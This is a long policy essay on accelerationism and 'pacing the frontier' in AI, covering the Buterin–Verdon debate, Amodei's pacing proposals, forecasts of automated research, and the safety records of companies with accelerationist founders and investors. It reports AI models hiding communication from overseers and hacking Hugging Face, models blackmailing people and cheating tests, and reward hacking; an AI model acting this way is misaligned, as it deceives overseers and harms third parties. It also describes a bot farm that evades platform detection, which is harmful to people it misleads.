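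Buterin's tests are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A model that finds security holes helps a system's owner repair them, but it also helps a thief break in. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest that defenders can stay ahead in cybersecurity if they get new models first, but they are less hopeful about biology. Giving defenders a head start also means withholding the model from everyone else for a while, so here Buterin's wish for defence conflicts with his wish for decentralisation.

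Defences take time as well. A company can improve software in weeks, but fitting air filters in every school would take years. If AI makes viruses easier to design before builders can install the filters, speeding up the defence won't be enough.

Buterin would start by making people legally liable for harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need a weekly signature from each of three international bodies to keep running. A signature would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company and spare its rival. Although Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist, this measure is much more drastic than what most supporters of pacing have in mind.

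### Verdon against Buterin

Buterin and Verdon debated for 98 minutes on a podcast released in March 2026. a16z crypto, which hosted the debate, describes the central question in its notes to the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. The two men discussed Verdon's thermodynamics, open hardware, autonomous agents and whether to slow AI down. Both favour open-source AI and fear a world in which a few people control the best systems.

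Verdon and Buterin disagree about what prevents power from becoming concentrated. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised the debate, Verdon holds that broad competition spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it. Buterin considers control of frontier AI by one company or state as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly.

Which of them is right depends partly on how AI grows. If it grows at a steady exponential rate, a company six months behind remains a serious rival, and Verdon's faith in competition is reasonable. If the growth rate keeps rising, a six-month lead matters more and more, and competition may produce the single winner he fears. Verdon therefore has his own reasons to care whether AI research is about to speed up.

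Buterin also said that he doesn't oppose AGI but would feel safer if it took eight years to arrive instead of four, as Coinlive reported. By the break-even calculation used earlier, those four extra years would mean about 124 million more deaths if AGI would prevent half of all deaths. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1.5 percentage points. The required reduction is small enough to make Buterin's preference reasonable, but only if people use the extra years well.

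### What the pacing statement asks for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of their leaders, published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can slow everyone at once. The employees therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing.

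The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't say how fast is too fast, who should decide, or what the tools would be. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wrote to the heads of three AI companies demanding that they pause development now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the statement, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave progress much faster than it is today. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both men, along with Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to braking, and pacing to refusing to fit a car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

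Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He recalls seeing little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those weak models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Grace's 2022 list of objections to slowing AI includes a similar idea, that safety work is best done just before the dangerous systems arrive. Amodei thinks that time has now come, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

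He gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been helping to build its own successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster. The other is the Hugging Face incident, after which he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others followed.
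2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law currently stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The law he wants would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the essay, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the main training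 of its next model by at least six weeks.

The effect of such a wait depends on how fast research is going. Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of its model. A 14-day wait would lengthen that by about 12%, and a 60-day wait by 50%, or less if the staff kept working with the old model during the wait. If automated research cut the four months to a single day, the 14-day wait would make each generation take 15 times as long, and the 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. Anthropic's own rule slows it little at present but would slow it a great deal in the case Amodei fears. The legal version would be a real burden even if that case never happened.

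In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's outline but thinks Amodei starts by asserting, without argument, that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. If superintelligence is dangerous even when developed carefully, limiting the speed of development only delays the danger.

### Why an accelerationist might want pacing

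Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology and management, argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that pacing is good for speed. He sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular among soldiers that slow is smooth and smooth is fast. Rushing causes mistakes, and fixing them can take longer than doing the job properly would have.

Leicht (2026) makes a political argument to the same effect in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht thinks techno-optimists should most fear a government that takes over AI or decides who may build it, and that this is most likely if AI improves so fast that it frightens politicians into doing something drastic. Slower progress would also give institutions and defenders time to adapt, which might reduce the need for other rules.

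An accelerationist can treat this as a trade. Pacing speeds up progress in the long run if

years lost to pacing < fall in the chance of a crackdown × years a crackdown would cost

Pacing that delayed progress by one year over a decade would still save time on average if it cut the chance of a crackdown that would delay progress by ten years by more than ten percentage points. Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example of excessive caution, lends some support to this argument. American regulators authorised no new reactors for more than 30 years after 1978. High costs had already hurt the industry, but the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made its position much worse. The industry might have been better off taking a few more years for careful engineering.

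The obvious objection is that a government could use the machinery for pacing to carry out the crackdown. Anyone who expects a government to abuse any power over AI won't want to let it enforce a speed limit. Rao and Leicht's argument is therefore best suited to accelerationists who think drastic intervention is likely anyway.

### How fast would automated research go?

Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to improve. Opponents of pacing mostly picture progress continuing at roughly today's pace, with better chatbots, doctors and science. That is very fast by historical standards, and most of the people who signed the statement want it too. But the signatories think AI may soon improve so quickly that nobody can check one model before it has built the next.

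Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives the most concrete version of this. He expects that once AI does all AI research, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will happen at least every 24 hours. Such a leap now takes three to six months, so he expects progress to become roughly 90 to 180 times faster.

A simple rule from computing shows what that requires. If AI does part of a job instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is

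1 ÷ share of the original time that AI can't shorten

If researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for experiments to run on their chips, the project would go only about 3.3 times faster even if AI did everything else instantly. The project could go 90 times faster only if the part AI can't shorten were about 1% of the original time. Hammond could answer that a brilliant AI researcher would need fewer and smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting. It might, but his forecast holds only if the waiting shrinks almost to nothing.

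Fist and Khan review the evidence and find it mixed. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent speed-up. Progress could also slow for lack of chips or data, and progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work.

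Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The law is a good reason to doubt that automation would be enough, because an automated laboratory might keep improving on tests it can score while improving much less elsewhere.

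Even a speed-up too small to count as an explosion could justify pacing. Leicht points out that passing a law may already take longer than building a new generation of models, and wonders what could go wrong in 2027 between two quarterly safety reports. If research went three times faster, regulators would have a third of the time to react to each model.

Fist and Khan think the two camps could compromise by agreeing in advance on thresholds. Limits would apply only to kinds of automated research judged, after careful analysis, likely to pose severe risks. Companies would then have incentives to move chips and staff into spreading the benefits of existing AI, or into research on safety and defence, which would look a lot like d/acc. Someone who thinks the speed-up will never happen should expect the limits never to apply, so they would give up little by agreeing to them, as long as the thresholds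 are hard to trigger by mistake.

### Could anyone enforce a speed limit?

Opponents of pacing have a good practical objection, which is that nobody knows how to measure the speed of AI development. Even Leicht, who is sympathetic to the idea, says no one knows what pacing means. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and direct limits on how much a model may improve at a time.

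Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but companies could game a limit on it. Much of modern training involves running a model on practice problems, which looks from outside like running it for customers. And if researchers find a way to get the same results with half the chips, a 50% cut in computing power would have no effect. Limits on improvement avoid that problem but require a measure of capability that everyone trusts. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes the science of measuring automated AI research as very early.

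A waiting period is easier to check than either, because an evaluator inside the company can see when staff start using a model. It can still fail if the company divides one large improvement into many small ones and says that none counts as a new model.

Opponents also fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency, as other temporary measures have. In 1842 Robert Peel's government brought back income tax in Britain for three years, and the British have paid it ever since. An agency with the power to stop AI research would have staff, a budget and probably some large companies that had adapted to it, all of which would make it harder to close. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would help, but it may not be enough, since Peel's tax was also supposed to expire.

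Mowshowitz accepts that pacing gives some group of people a way to steer, and that this is worth worrying about. But he doubts that leaving nobody in charge would preserve freedom if AI systems came to outperform people at everything. Governments may also improvise a power if none has been planned. Without a good design ready, Leicht expects frightened politicians to shut a laboratory or two, or to ban new models outright. Fist and Khan cite the proposed ban on AI data centres as a blunt measure that would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI. This is a fair reply to people who think a crisis is coming, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't expect one.

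Amodei relies on evaluators inside each company to ensure that rivals comply, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, disputes the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) adds that pacing may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Both arguments are good reasons to put the limits in law rather than leave them to the companies.

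Hammond would begin with an agreement among the American companies, under a law that gives them some antitrust exemptions. The agreement would cover shared safety practices, outside testing, incident reports and coordinated delays. He admits that this leaves China for later. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks the danger is already high enough that a lab should stop even if its rivals carry on. In Grace's game, stopping alone is the right choice once the risk is great enough. Mowshowitz doesn't think the risk is that high yet, though he is less sure than he was.

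### Measuring the speed-up

The disagreement about pace can partly be tested by measurement. In January 2026 METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and in November it put the figure at about 3.6 months. This supports those who expect acceleration. But METR had also added new, harder tasks, and companies were spending more on chips, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from AI doing research.

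The next figures should be more revealing. If the doubling time settles at around three months while AI takes over more of the research, the opponents of pacing will have been right that bottlenecks hold back progress. If it falls to two months and then to one, the signatories' fears will look justified. Revenue is a poorer guide. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

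Companies could also test the cause directly by giving some research teams their newest model and others an older one, with the same number of chips for each team, and comparing how long the teams take to reach a result. If they also published what share of a project's time their staff spend waiting for experiments, outsiders could work out the largest speed-up to expect.

Failures of oversight are harder to count, because a careful company finds more of them. A better measure would be how long each failure lasted before anybody noticed. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and the company found out only after the models had hacked Hugging Face. If a fault takes three months to find and a new generation of models arrives every month, the company will have built three generations with that fault. Oversight is keeping up only if the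 time to find faults falls at least as fast as the time between models. Evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to record both.

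## What founders who reject caution have built and released

Several people who have publicly rejected caution about AI, or at least argued against slowing it, also run companies, so readers can compare their arguments with what they make. Verdon designs chips. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize sell training material to AI laboratories. The founders of Nous Research publish language models, and Hotz has one company that helps cars drive themselves and another that sells computers.

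The same questions apply to each company: how close its product is to the frontier, what it publishes about risk, whether it tests for dangerous abilities before a release, and whether it has ever held something back. The kind of product matters most, because a firm that trains no models has no system card to publish.

### Extropic's chips

Verdon's company, Extropic, has the closest tie to e/acc and is a long way from building a frontier model. In a post as Beff Jezos, quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he contrasted himself with people who claim to be building an artificial god and wrote, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He founded Extropic with Trevor McCourt, who had also worked on quantum computing at Google, and in December 2023 they announced $14.1 million from investors.

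An ordinary chip uses enough power to drown out the random jostling of electrons, so that a 0 stays a 0. Extropic's chips make use of the jostling. Their basic part is the pbit, or probabilistic bit, a tiny circuit that flips between −1 and +1. A programmer sets the odds, which also depend on the other pbits it is wired to:

average value of a pbit = tanh(bias + sum of weight × value over its neighbours)

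The function tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. If the part in brackets is 0, the pbit is +1 half the time and averages 0. If it is 1, the pbit is +1 about 88% of the time and averages 0.76. Neural networks do huge numbers of sums like this one, so a chip that does them with very little power would be useful. But the answer is an average of random samples, and doubling its precision takes four times as many samples.

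When Extropic (2025) announced its first chip, X0, it described the chip as too small to be commercially useful. The company shipped dozens of desktop machines built around X0 and gave a handful of partners, including frontier AI laboratories and several governments, early access to the chip, according to Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces the next chip, Z1, which has 269,568 pbits and uses less than a watt. The company has finished the design and expects to give early users access in 2027. It also plans a cluster of a billion pbits, which would take about 3,700 of the chips.

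The company's first open model, published in September, showed how far this is from the frontier. It is a language model redesigned so that Z1 could run much of it. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) compares it with GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The new model's best training runs used about 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and reached a loss of about 4.3, against 3.4 for GPT-2 small. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 4.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 74 equally likely options, and a loss of 3.4 to choosing among about 30.

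They extend the trend to estimate that matching GPT-2 small would take about 50 times more computing than those runs. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten million times as many as Extropic used. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for months because it was worried about misuse, but it published the small one immediately.

The estimated energy savings are more impressive. The researchers estimate that an operation on Z1 takes about a thousandth of the energy it would on a graphics chip, but that their design needs about ten times as many operations as GPT-2 to perform as well. The net saving would be about a hundredfold. It may be smaller, because the trend line ignores the rounding of numbers that the real chip would require.

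Neither the summer announcement nor the one about government money mentions misuse or safety. We can infer little about Verdon's beliefs from this, because chip makers rarely publish risk reports and there is no dangerous model to test. A rival, Normal Computing, is also working on thermodynamic chips. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, features one called CN101, and *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the work of Crooks and his team at Normal Computing. Crooks, the physicist whose relation Verdon and bayeslord misapplied, is therefore competing with Verdon, and people evidently don't have to support e/acc to want such a chip.

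Government funding fits the philosophy less well. In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times what it raised in its 2023 funding round. The letter isn't binding, and payment would depend on meeting milestones. Verdon, who fears that governments will take control of AI, said he was proud to work with the Trump administration. He can consistently sell to a government without wanting it to rule him, but the milestones would give officials some say over his work.

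If Extropic's chips succeed as a cheap alternative, they would affect safety mainly by making it much harder to limit AI through hardware. Proposals to do so, such as Buterin's weekly signatures, are easier to enforce while only a few factories can make the best chips. Extropic says it can use older manufacturing processes, which many factories have, including plenty in China. Verdon might welcome harder enforcement, since he wants computing power spread widely. For now, though, Z1 can't replace the chips that train frontier models.

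### Mechanize and its customers

Mechanize is much closer to the frontier, though it trains no models either. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), wrote in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* that they wanted to enable the full automation of the economy "as soon as possible". They put the market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. All three came from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*.

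Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments, which are practice workplaces for AI. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents* (2025) gives the example of a simulated web browser where an AI agent must buy a pair of socks. The agent tries many times, and a program grades each attempt. The laboratory training the model then adjusts it to make the behavior that earned good grades more likely. Mechanize is starting with environments for software engineering, with tasks such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug.

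Mechanize's home page describes its customers only as "the leading AI labs". Two people familiar with the matter told TechCrunch in September 2025 that Anthropic was one of them, and both companies declined to comment. The report is plausible, since Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who was working at Anthropic by spring 2025, was one of Mechanize's first investors.

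Anthropic, a laboratory known for its caution, probably bought training material from Mechanize, whose founders think caution about AI is mostly mistaken. The material was sensitive because AI research is largely software engineering, so environments that teach models to program help to automate AI research, which Amodei now wants to slow down. He called for the slowdown a year after the reported purchases, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic still buys from Mechanize.

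Anthropic could defend the purchase. A practice workplace isn't dangerous in itself, and Anthropic decides what to train, how to test the result and whether to release it. The seller's opinion of extinction risk also doesn't affect the quality of a bug-fixing exercise.

In November 2025, Mechanize's founders published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to critics of their work who say it will destroy the world. They criticise the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone. They say the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that anyone could test on today's systems. They add that when AI models have blackmailed people or cheated in tests, the behaviour was rare and looked human rather than alien.

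Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one try at making AI safe, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone can't be corrected afterwards. Barnett and his co-founders answer that AI will pass through many stages before it is that strong. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. These stages would give developers time for the trial and error that Barnett credits with making other technologies safe.

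The argument about middle stages is good, but it depends on developers noticing the faults. The Hugging Face incident, eight months later, supports both sides. OpenAI did respond, as the essay would predict, but only after it had failed to notice its models' message board for months. The fact that a model's faults look human is not much comfort either, since people also blackmail one another and seize power.

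The same essay concedes that "reward hacking" is a real concern. A model reward hacks when it gets a good grade without doing the task, for instance by looking up the answer. A model trained in a badly built environment learns to do this, so the quality of Mechanize's product also affects safety.

The market rewards this kind of quality. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, heard from 18 people who build, sell or use environments, and resistance to reward hacking was the quality those people asked for most consistently. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory then spends around $2,400 on computing to train a model on it, so a cheap, flawed task can waste more money than it saves. That helps explain, without reference to anyone's philosophy, why Mechanize offered engineers salaries of $500,000.

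This kind of commercial pressure discourages cheating that customers can detect, but it gives nobody a reason to ask whether a model should have the skill at all. A seller worried about that might refuse to build environments for hacking or AI research. Mechanize has announced no such limits.

Mechanize's influence on the frontier is probably modest. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists a workforce of 30 to 50 people and a $9.1 million funding round in April 2026 that valued the company at $500 million. The investors included Adam D'Angelo, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. Larger firms such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments, and the laboratories build many of their own. If Mechanize closed, its customers would lose some good environments and buy others. Its founders' own theory implies this, since they think someone else will soon build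 whatever one company doesn't.

### Nous Research and models that refuse less

Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra founded Nous Research in 2023. The company publishes models, and its mission statement commits it to the "unrestricted availability and use" of open language models. In *Open Source AI Ethics*, the company says it favours safety but rejects secrecy as a way to achieve it, calling this "security theatre" and arguing that every organisation leaks sooner or later.

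Leaks do happen, and laboratories should plan for them. But keeping weights private can still reduce harm, because a stolen model usually reaches a few capable thieves, while a published one is available to everybody on the first day.

Nous's best-documented release is Hermes 4, from August 2025. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nous started with Meta's Llama 3.1 for the two larger versions and Alibaba's Qwen3 for the smallest, then trained them further on about five million examples. For the largest version, this took 71,616 hours of chip time, or about 16 days on 192 chips. Meta had used some 31 million hours, on slower chips, to train the Llama model it was based on.

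They call the result "neutrally-aligned", meaning roughly that it follows the user's wishes instead of the developer's policy. To measure this, they wrote RefusalBench, a set of 166 requests in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A model scores higher the more requests it answers, except in three categories where it scores higher for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

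| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, largest version, reasoning first | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 (from Musk's company xAI) | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, largest version, answering directly | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's version | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Hermes 4's scores don't support the description in VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT without content*, which said the model was designed to respond to nearly any request. If the test requests are spread evenly over the categories, a model that answered everything would score about 91, and a score of 57 would mean that Hermes 4 turned down between 37% and 47% of the requests Nous wanted it to answer.

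Refusing less can be an improvement, since novelists, nurses and security researchers all run into models that refuse reasonable questions. But apart from the three exceptions, RefusalBench doesn't separate those questions from dangerous ones. Nous lists the score under "alignment", so a model counts as better aligned when it helps with more requests, whether they are harmful or harmless.

The body of the Hermes 4 report covers mathematics, coding, general knowledge, creative writing and much else, but it describes no tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, which announces a later model, claims the best RefusalBench score of any popular model and mentions no such tests either.

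Nous can reasonably defend releasing Hermes 4 because it was less capable than the best open models of its day. On a set of hard science questions, the largest version scored 70.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 78.1. Anyone with bad intentions could already download R1 and retrain it to refuse less, so Nous increased open models' compliance more than their capability. Its work still helps people who would misuse a model but lack the skill or patience to retrain one, though the number of such people is unknown.

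A small budget also used to explain the missing tests, but that excuse is getting weaker. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M at $1.5B* puts the company's earlier funding at about $70 million, and Nous Research has since announced another $90 million. It has also shown that it can pay for thorough testing when it cares about the result. In 2026 it retrained a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, to reinforce what it calls Western values, and checked the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. This was an odd project for a company that had advertised neutrality a year earlier. The retrained model is probably the one that LLM Reference's *Nous Research* lists as Arete-27B, released on 6 November.

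Nous has also tried to train models without relying on big data centres. It trained Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, a network that links computers in different places over the internet and coordinates them through a cryptocurrency's ledger. For comparison, its engineers also trained the same model in the ordinary way, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests.

If developers could train frontier models this way, governments would find training runs much harder to inspect, but no developer can yet. Psyche used 24 groups of machines to further train a 36-billion-parameter model that another company had already trained. If the run used twice as much text as Hermes 4, as Nous's description suggests, it took around a thousandth of the computing estimated for GPT-4.

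Psyche looks like the work of people who believe in decentralisation, because most small companies would rent a data centre, and Nous had one available. But Nous also had a financial incentive. The cryptocurrency investor Paradigm led the company's $50 million funding round in 2025, which valued a token that Nous hadn't yet launched at $1 billion.

### Hotz, the regulator and the driver's eyes

Hotz has the longest record, starting in 2016, when his company comma.ai was about to sell the comma one, a $999 device that let certain cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways. In October the American road safety agency wrote to ask how he knew it was safe, and threatened daily fines if he didn't answer. Hotz cancelled the product within a day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

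A month later he published the software, called openpilot, for anyone to download. The agency had delayed his device, but it could hardly recall software once it was public. Open model weights pose the same problem on a larger scale. This is a rare case in which an accelerationist's dislike of regulation clearly changed what his company released, since a company that only wanted to sell devices would probably have answered the agency's letter.

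comma.ai's later devices have a camera that watches the driver, which is harder to reconcile with the caricature of a reckless founder. If the driver looks away for too long, the system sounds an alert, and if that doesn't work it slows the car. The company tells people who modify openpilot not to disable or weaken this monitoring, and threatens to ban them and their users from its servers if they do. In 2020 the American magazine Consumer Reports ranked the system first out of 18, ahead of Tesla's and Cadillac's, based on five criteria that included keeping drivers attentive.

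Hotz believes that people should be free to inspect and modify the AI they own, yet he restricts what his customers can do with their own cars, for their safety and everyone else's. These positions are compatible because the code is open and the ban covers only comma.ai's servers, but he clearly doesn't think that freedom alone will keep drivers safe.

The difference between cars and language models may be how directly harm affects the maker. A car crash happens within seconds of the mistake, often injures the customer, and leaves a log that helps identify the cause. Someone harmed with the help of a language model may never learn which model was used. Hotz had strong reasons to take driver monitoring seriously whatever he thought about AI in general, while a company that publishes model weights has fewer reasons to take similar precautions.

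Hotz's other company, tiny corp, raised $5.1 million in 2023. It writes tinygrad, free software for running neural networks, and sells the tinybox, a powerful computer for running AI at home or in an office. The first version cost $15,000. The tinybox is the kind of cheap, privately owned hardware that Hotz asks for in his essay on feudalism. Selling it also makes business sense, because some people don't want to rent computing power from Amazon. The company doesn't train frontier models, so it has none to test or withhold.

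### Mistral grows up

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, is a borderline case. He told The New York Times in 2024 that he doesn't believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. He was rejecting the main reason for caution, but not arguing that AI should be developed faster.

Mistral's first release, in September 2023, became a symbol for both supporters and opponents of safety constraints. The company posted a bare download link on Twitter for Mistral 7B, a small but unusually good model with a licence that let anyone use it for anything. In the accompanying notes, Mistral wrote that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company looked forward to working with others on guardrails. Paul Röttger, a language model safety researcher, tried it for 20 minutes and said he was shocked by how readily it followed malicious instructions.

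The company soon became more conventional. In February 2024 it released its best model, Mistral Large, as a paid service without publishing the weights. In May, at a summit in Seoul, it and other developers each promised to publish a safety framework. In July 2025 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

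Mistral had business and legal reasons to do all this, whether or not Mensch changed his mind about AGI. Banks and government departments want a supplier that follows the rules, and a European company can't easily avoid European law. Keeping the weights of Mistral Large private was also a way to charge for the model.

### The companies compared

| Company | Distance from the frontier | Published on risk | Tests for danger before release | Held back or restricted |
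|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropic | Very far; its first model is still short of GPT-2 small | Nothing in its main 2026 announcements | None described | Nothing known |
| Mechanize | Supplies frontier laboratories but trains no models | An essay against fears of extinction | Left to its customers | Nothing known |
| Nous Research | Behind the best open models in 2025 | Refusal scores and a defence of openness | None described for Hermes 4 | Rewards refusal in three categories |
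| comma.ai | Makes driving software, not general-purpose AI | Safety rules for openpilot | Tests its driving software | Cancelled the comma one; bans versions without driver monitoring |
| tiny corp | Sells computers and software | Nothing known | No frontier models to test | Nothing known |
| Mistral | Small model in 2023; larger ones since | One line on moderation in 2023; formal commitments by 2025 | None described in 2023 | Weights of Mistral Large, for commercial reasons |

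Most of the gaps in these companies' safety reporting are due to the kind of product they make. Extropic and tiny corp would have little to put in a safety report whatever their founders believed. Mechanize could say more than it does about which skills it is willing to teach AI models. But its larger competitors sell similar training environments without a plan to automate the economy, so its founders' beliefs explain their essays better than they explain what the company sells.

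Belief explains more about Nous. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta also publish weights, but their models refused far more often on Nous's own test. Nous paid to retrain models from Meta and Alibaba, then advertised the difference. Some customers want models that refuse less, so this could also bring in business, but a company without Nous's conviction would have been less likely to make refusal its headline measure. Belief also explains why Hotz gave away openpilot instead of answering the regulator, though not the driver monitoring, which is the most cautious entry in the table.

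None of the companies with an avowedly accelerationist founder trains a frontier model, so none is yet the reckless developer that sets the level of danger for everyone. They are more likely to affect that danger indirectly, through what they supply to larger laboratories and what they make easier for people outside those laboratories. Nous could change that most quickly, because it can retrain the best open model available. If it spends some of its new $90 million testing its next models for dangerous abilities, it probably hadn't done so before because it lacked the money. Conviction will be the better explanation for the lack of testing if Nous continues to publish only refusal scores.

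## What accelerationist investors pay for: companies and politics

A founder runs one or two companies, but an investor can back hundreds and also help elect the politicians who regulate them. Andreessen's firm, a16z, is the obvious one to examine because he wrote the manifesto and has far more money to act on it than people who only put "e/acc" in their profiles. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* says the firm manages over $100 billion. It also cites a New York Times count of more than $115.5 million in a16z donations to political committees for the 2026 midterms.

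If a16z spends this money according to its beliefs, it should prefer companies that speed AI up, avoid companies that hold it back, and oppose restraints even when they would apply to its competitors.

### Eighteen notorious companies

In January 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, published a survey of 18 a16z investments. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, says the investments total hundreds of millions of dollars. The list includes gambling and finance companies, but several sell AI products.

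The survey covers Doublespeed in the most detail. The company got $1 million in October 2025 through Speedrun, a16z's programme for very young start-ups. It uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts that post AI-generated advertising. Before posting, each account spends time searching for keywords and scrolling through videos, and AI decides whether it should comment or swipe on, so that the platform's software classifies it as a real user. In a promotional video, the company calls itself "the only VC-backed bot farm in America". Its founder, Zuhair Lakhani, said the kind of supplement advertising he used to make for old people should be "kind of illegal", but Johnston reports that Doublespeed takes supplement advertising anyway.

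Cluely sells an assistant that secretly feeds its user answers during job interviews, exams and dates, and became known for the slogan "cheat on everything". a16z invested $15 million in the company. According to daily.dev's *Why a16z VC believes that Cluely, the ‘cheat on everything’ startup*, the a16z partner Bryan Kim thinks momentum now matters more than a finished product, because a large company such as OpenAI can quickly copy any feature. Cluely's founder launched marketing campaigns months before the company had a product.

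Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and a16z led its $150 million funding round in 2023. In August 2024 a licensing deal with Google bought out the company's early investors, so a16z had probably taken its profit by that October, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

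a16z led a $5.1 million funding round in Civitai, a site where people share models that generate images. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investors backing AI startup linked to nonconsensual porn* (2023) reports 404 Media's finding that the site made money from sexual images of real people who hadn't agreed to them. Users could offer "bounties" for a model of a particular person. Johnston describes a platform with thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which depict identifiable women. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors.

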